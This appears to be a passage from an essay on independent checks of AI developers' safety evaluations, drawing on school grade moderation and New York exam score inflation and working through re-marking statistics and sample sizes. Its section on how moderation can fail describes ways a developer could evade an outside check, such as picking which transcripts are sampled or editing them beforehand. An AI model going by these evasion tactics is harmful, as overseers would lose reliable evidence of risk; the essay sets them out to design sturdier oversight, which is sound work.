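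The experts were initially satisfied with 85% of these schools. They questioned the other 15%, about 165 schools, and in most cases eventually accepted either the original grades or revised ones. The share of A-level entries graded A or above still rose by 6.2 percentage points that year.

These two facts are compatible because the experts judged whether the work as a whole supported the teacher's grade, rather than re-marking it. Suppose a school has 100 students: 25 clearly deserve an A, 20 are on the border between A and B, and 55 are clearly below. A neutral grader might give an A to half of the borderline students, for a total of 35. A lenient teacher gives one to all 20, for a total of 45. An expert who asks whether the work could support each grade will accept all 45, because an A is reasonable for borderline work. An examiner who re-marked the work without seeing the teacher's grades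 would give about ten fewer As than the teacher did.

The 2021 checks tested whether each grade was plausible, which can catch a school that invents results, but not whether grades were at the right level overall. A reviewer who judges whether each decision in a developer's safety report is reasonable is doing the same kind of check. If the developer has decided 20 close calls in its own favour, each decision may be defensible while the report as a whole is too favourable.

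### What central marking changed in New York

Evidence from New York shows more directly what happens when outsiders mark exams. High school students there take Regents exams and generally need 65 out of 100 in five core subjects to earn a standard diploma. Until 2012, teachers at the students' own schools marked the exams.

In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) studied about 1.6 million of these exams taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores well away from the pass marks and used it to estimate how many students should have scored just above and just below each pass mark. Far more students had just passed, and far fewer had just failed, than they estimated. Andrews (2016) reports that students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

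Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers had inflated about 44% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or about 6% of all exams. Two reforms then changed who looked at these exams.

| Exams taken | Who marked them | Scores lifted over the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 to 2010 | The student's own school, which also re-scored near misses | About 44% of near misses |
| 2011 | The student's own school, without re-scoring | About 80% less than before |
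| From 2012 | Teachers from other schools, at central sites | None detected |

In maths and science, a second group of teachers had to re-score the written answers on any paper with 60 to 64 points, to make sure the score was accurate. Nobody had to re-score papers with 65 to 69 points, so re-scoring could turn a narrow failure into a pass but never the reverse. Anthropic made a similar mistake when it followed up only with the five staff whose survey answers about Claude Opus 4.6 were worrying. Honest correction of errors does not explain the whole pattern in New York, however, because teachers had given students just enough points to pass, leaving nearly all the extra maths and science scores exactly on the pass mark.

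Pressure on schools and staff bonuses do not seem to explain why teachers inflated scores. Dee and colleagues found that teachers inflated 60% of near misses before New York began judging schools by their exam results, and 42% afterwards. In an experiment that linked staff bonuses partly to exam results, schools with bonuses inflated 41% of near misses and schools without them 44%. The researchers think teachers mainly wanted to help their students. An AI company could therefore stop paying its testers in shares and still get lenient results, whereas central marking worked whatever the teachers' motives were.

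An inflated score made a student about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate. But it also made the student about 10 percentage points less likely to meet the requirements for an advanced diploma, probably because some students moved on without mastering the basics.

This method detects only scores that teachers raised past a cutoff. If they had also added two points to every paper, the curve would have stayed smooth. The New York results show that outside marking ended leniency at the pass mark, but they provide little evidence about leniency elsewhere on the scale.

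### Re-marking a developer's transcripts

Suppose a developer tests its model with 1,000 requests and marks 40 of the transcripts (4%) as harmful. An outsider then marks a random sample of 200 transcripts without seeing the developer's verdicts.

| Developer's verdict | Transcripts in the sample | Outsider marks as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 8 |
| Harmless | 192 | 6 |
| Total | 200 | 14 |

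The developer missed 6 of the 14 harmful transcripts (43%), even though the outsider agrees with the developer on 97% of all the transcripts.

As in coursework moderation, the correction should apply to all the transcripts. Changing only the six verdicts that the outsider happened to find would raise the total to 46 in 1,000. The outsider missed nothing in the sample, but nobody has re-marked the other 768 transcripts that the developer called harmless, and they probably contain harmful ones at the same rate:

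corrected rate = 4% + 96% × 6/192 = 4% + 3% = 7%

The uncertainty comes from the second part. If all 40 of the developer's harmful verdicts are right, the margin of error is:

1.96 × 0.96 × √(0.031 × 0.969 / 192) ≈ 2.4 percentage points

The 95% interval is therefore roughly 4.6% to 9.4%. This formula is imprecise with only six missed cases in the sample, and a more exact method gives about 5% to 10%. By either method, the developer's 4% is too low by the outsider's standard.

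Eight confirmed verdicts are too few to show that all 40 are right. If a quarter of the 40 turned out to be harmless, the corrected rate would fall to 6%. The outsider could settle this by re-marking the other 32. Re-marking everything the developer called harmful, along with a random sample of the rest, gives a more precise answer for little extra work.

The outsider may also be too strict. A third person, who does not know which side gave which verdict, should therefore decide the six disputed cases. If that person agrees with the developer on all six, the 4% stands. If the dispute is about what "harmful" means, both sides can publish their definitions and the rate under each.

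Even if the outsider had found no harmful transcripts among the 192, up to about 1.5% of the transcripts that the developer called harmless could still be harmful.

### How many cases a fresh test needs

Re-marking cannot show whether the developer chose easy requests or stopped too early. The outsider has to run new tests to find that out, and chance then affects both sides' results. The table shows how many cases each side needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

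| Developer's pass rate | Outsider's pass rate | Cases needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | About 60 |
| 90% | 80% | About 200 |
| 90% | 85% | About 680 |
| 90% | 88% | About 3,800 |

An outsider who checks 200 cases can usually tell a 90% pass rate from an 80% one, but will often miss a five-point gap. Failing to find a difference in a small test is therefore weak evidence that the developer's score was accurate.

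The cases also have to be independent. Suppose the 200 requests are 20 distinct requests, each worded in ten ways. A model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the others. If the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 requests provide about as much information as 36 independent ones (200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). The outsider should report the number of distinct requests as well as the total.

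Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, propose a permanent system of this kind. An independent evaluator would repeat 2% of the evaluations that organisations submit. It would repeat at least one from each organisation per cycle, and most of the remaining repeats would be for systems that scored close to a safety limit. If a repeat fell outside the confidence interval in the original report, the evaluator would flag it, and a designated governance body would settle any disagreement using the recorded evidence. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the conflict of interest in self-evaluation but doesn't remove it.

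Covering every organisation is sensible, but the interval is a generous tolerance for a repeat test. It shows how much a score might change with different questions, whereas the repeat uses the same questions and settings, so its score should be much closer to the original. A developer that reports 90% on 100 questions has an interval of about 84% to 96%, so the rule would not flag a repeat that scored 85%. The rule also gives more leeway to developers that test on fewer questions, because their intervals are wider.

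### How moderation can fail

The simplest failure is to let the developer choose the sample. In the example, about 30 of the 960 transcripts that the developer called harmless are harmful. A developer that suspected which ones they were could send 200 others, and the outsider would find nothing wrong. To prevent this, the developer should give the outsider a numbered list and a sealed copy of all the transcripts, including any runs it discarded, before the outsider draws the sample. Without the sealed copy, a developer given the 48 hours that English schools had in 2021 would have ample time to edit the transcripts.

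Graders may also inflate their scores because they expect a reduction. Some teachers may have done this in 2020, and when the adjustment was dropped, any inflated grades stood, which put students with cautious teachers at a disadvantage. Some people also worried that schools would protect their regular students' grades by ranking private candidates, who are not regular students there, below them. Ofqual responded by leaving private candidates out of each school's calculation.

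Re-marking is harder to exploit than a flat reduction. If an outsider would mark 7% of the transcripts as harmful, the corrected rate will be about 7% whether the developer reports 4% or 1%, as long as the sample is large enough. The developer and the outsider should agree in advance on what happens if the moderation cannot be completed. If the developer's figure becomes the official result, as teachers' grades did in 2020, the developer gains from both inflating the score and obstructing the check.

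Past records are a poor basis for adjusting the scores of AI models. Most schools get similar results from one year to the next, but a new model can do things that its predecessor could not. Suppose a developer's last four models gave harmful answers 2% of the time and the new one gives them 7% of the time. A formula like Ofqual's would pull the new figure down towards 2% and hide the increase. METR relied partly on the long-term trend when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol, because its own measurements were so uncertain. That was reasonable, but it would have worked badly if Sol had broken the trend. Ofqual had to predict grades because no student had sat the exam, whereas an outsider with access to a model can test it. A developer's record is more useful for deciding how much of its work to re-mark. If its last three reports understated harm, the moderator should re-mark a larger sample next time.

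Finally, people may reject the adjusted result. A developer whose 4% becomes 7% will say the outsider was too strict, and its customers may not know whom to believe. The Office for Statistics Regulation recommends being open about a statistical model's aims and limits, testing whether the people affected will accept it, and making the grounds for appeal clear. For AI tests, the outsider could publish the marking rules and sampling method beforehand, then report both figures and the number of disputed transcripts. It could also publish those transcripts, or give them to a government institute if they are too dangerous to release. Readers who doubt the 7% could then read the six answers and judge whether they are harmful.
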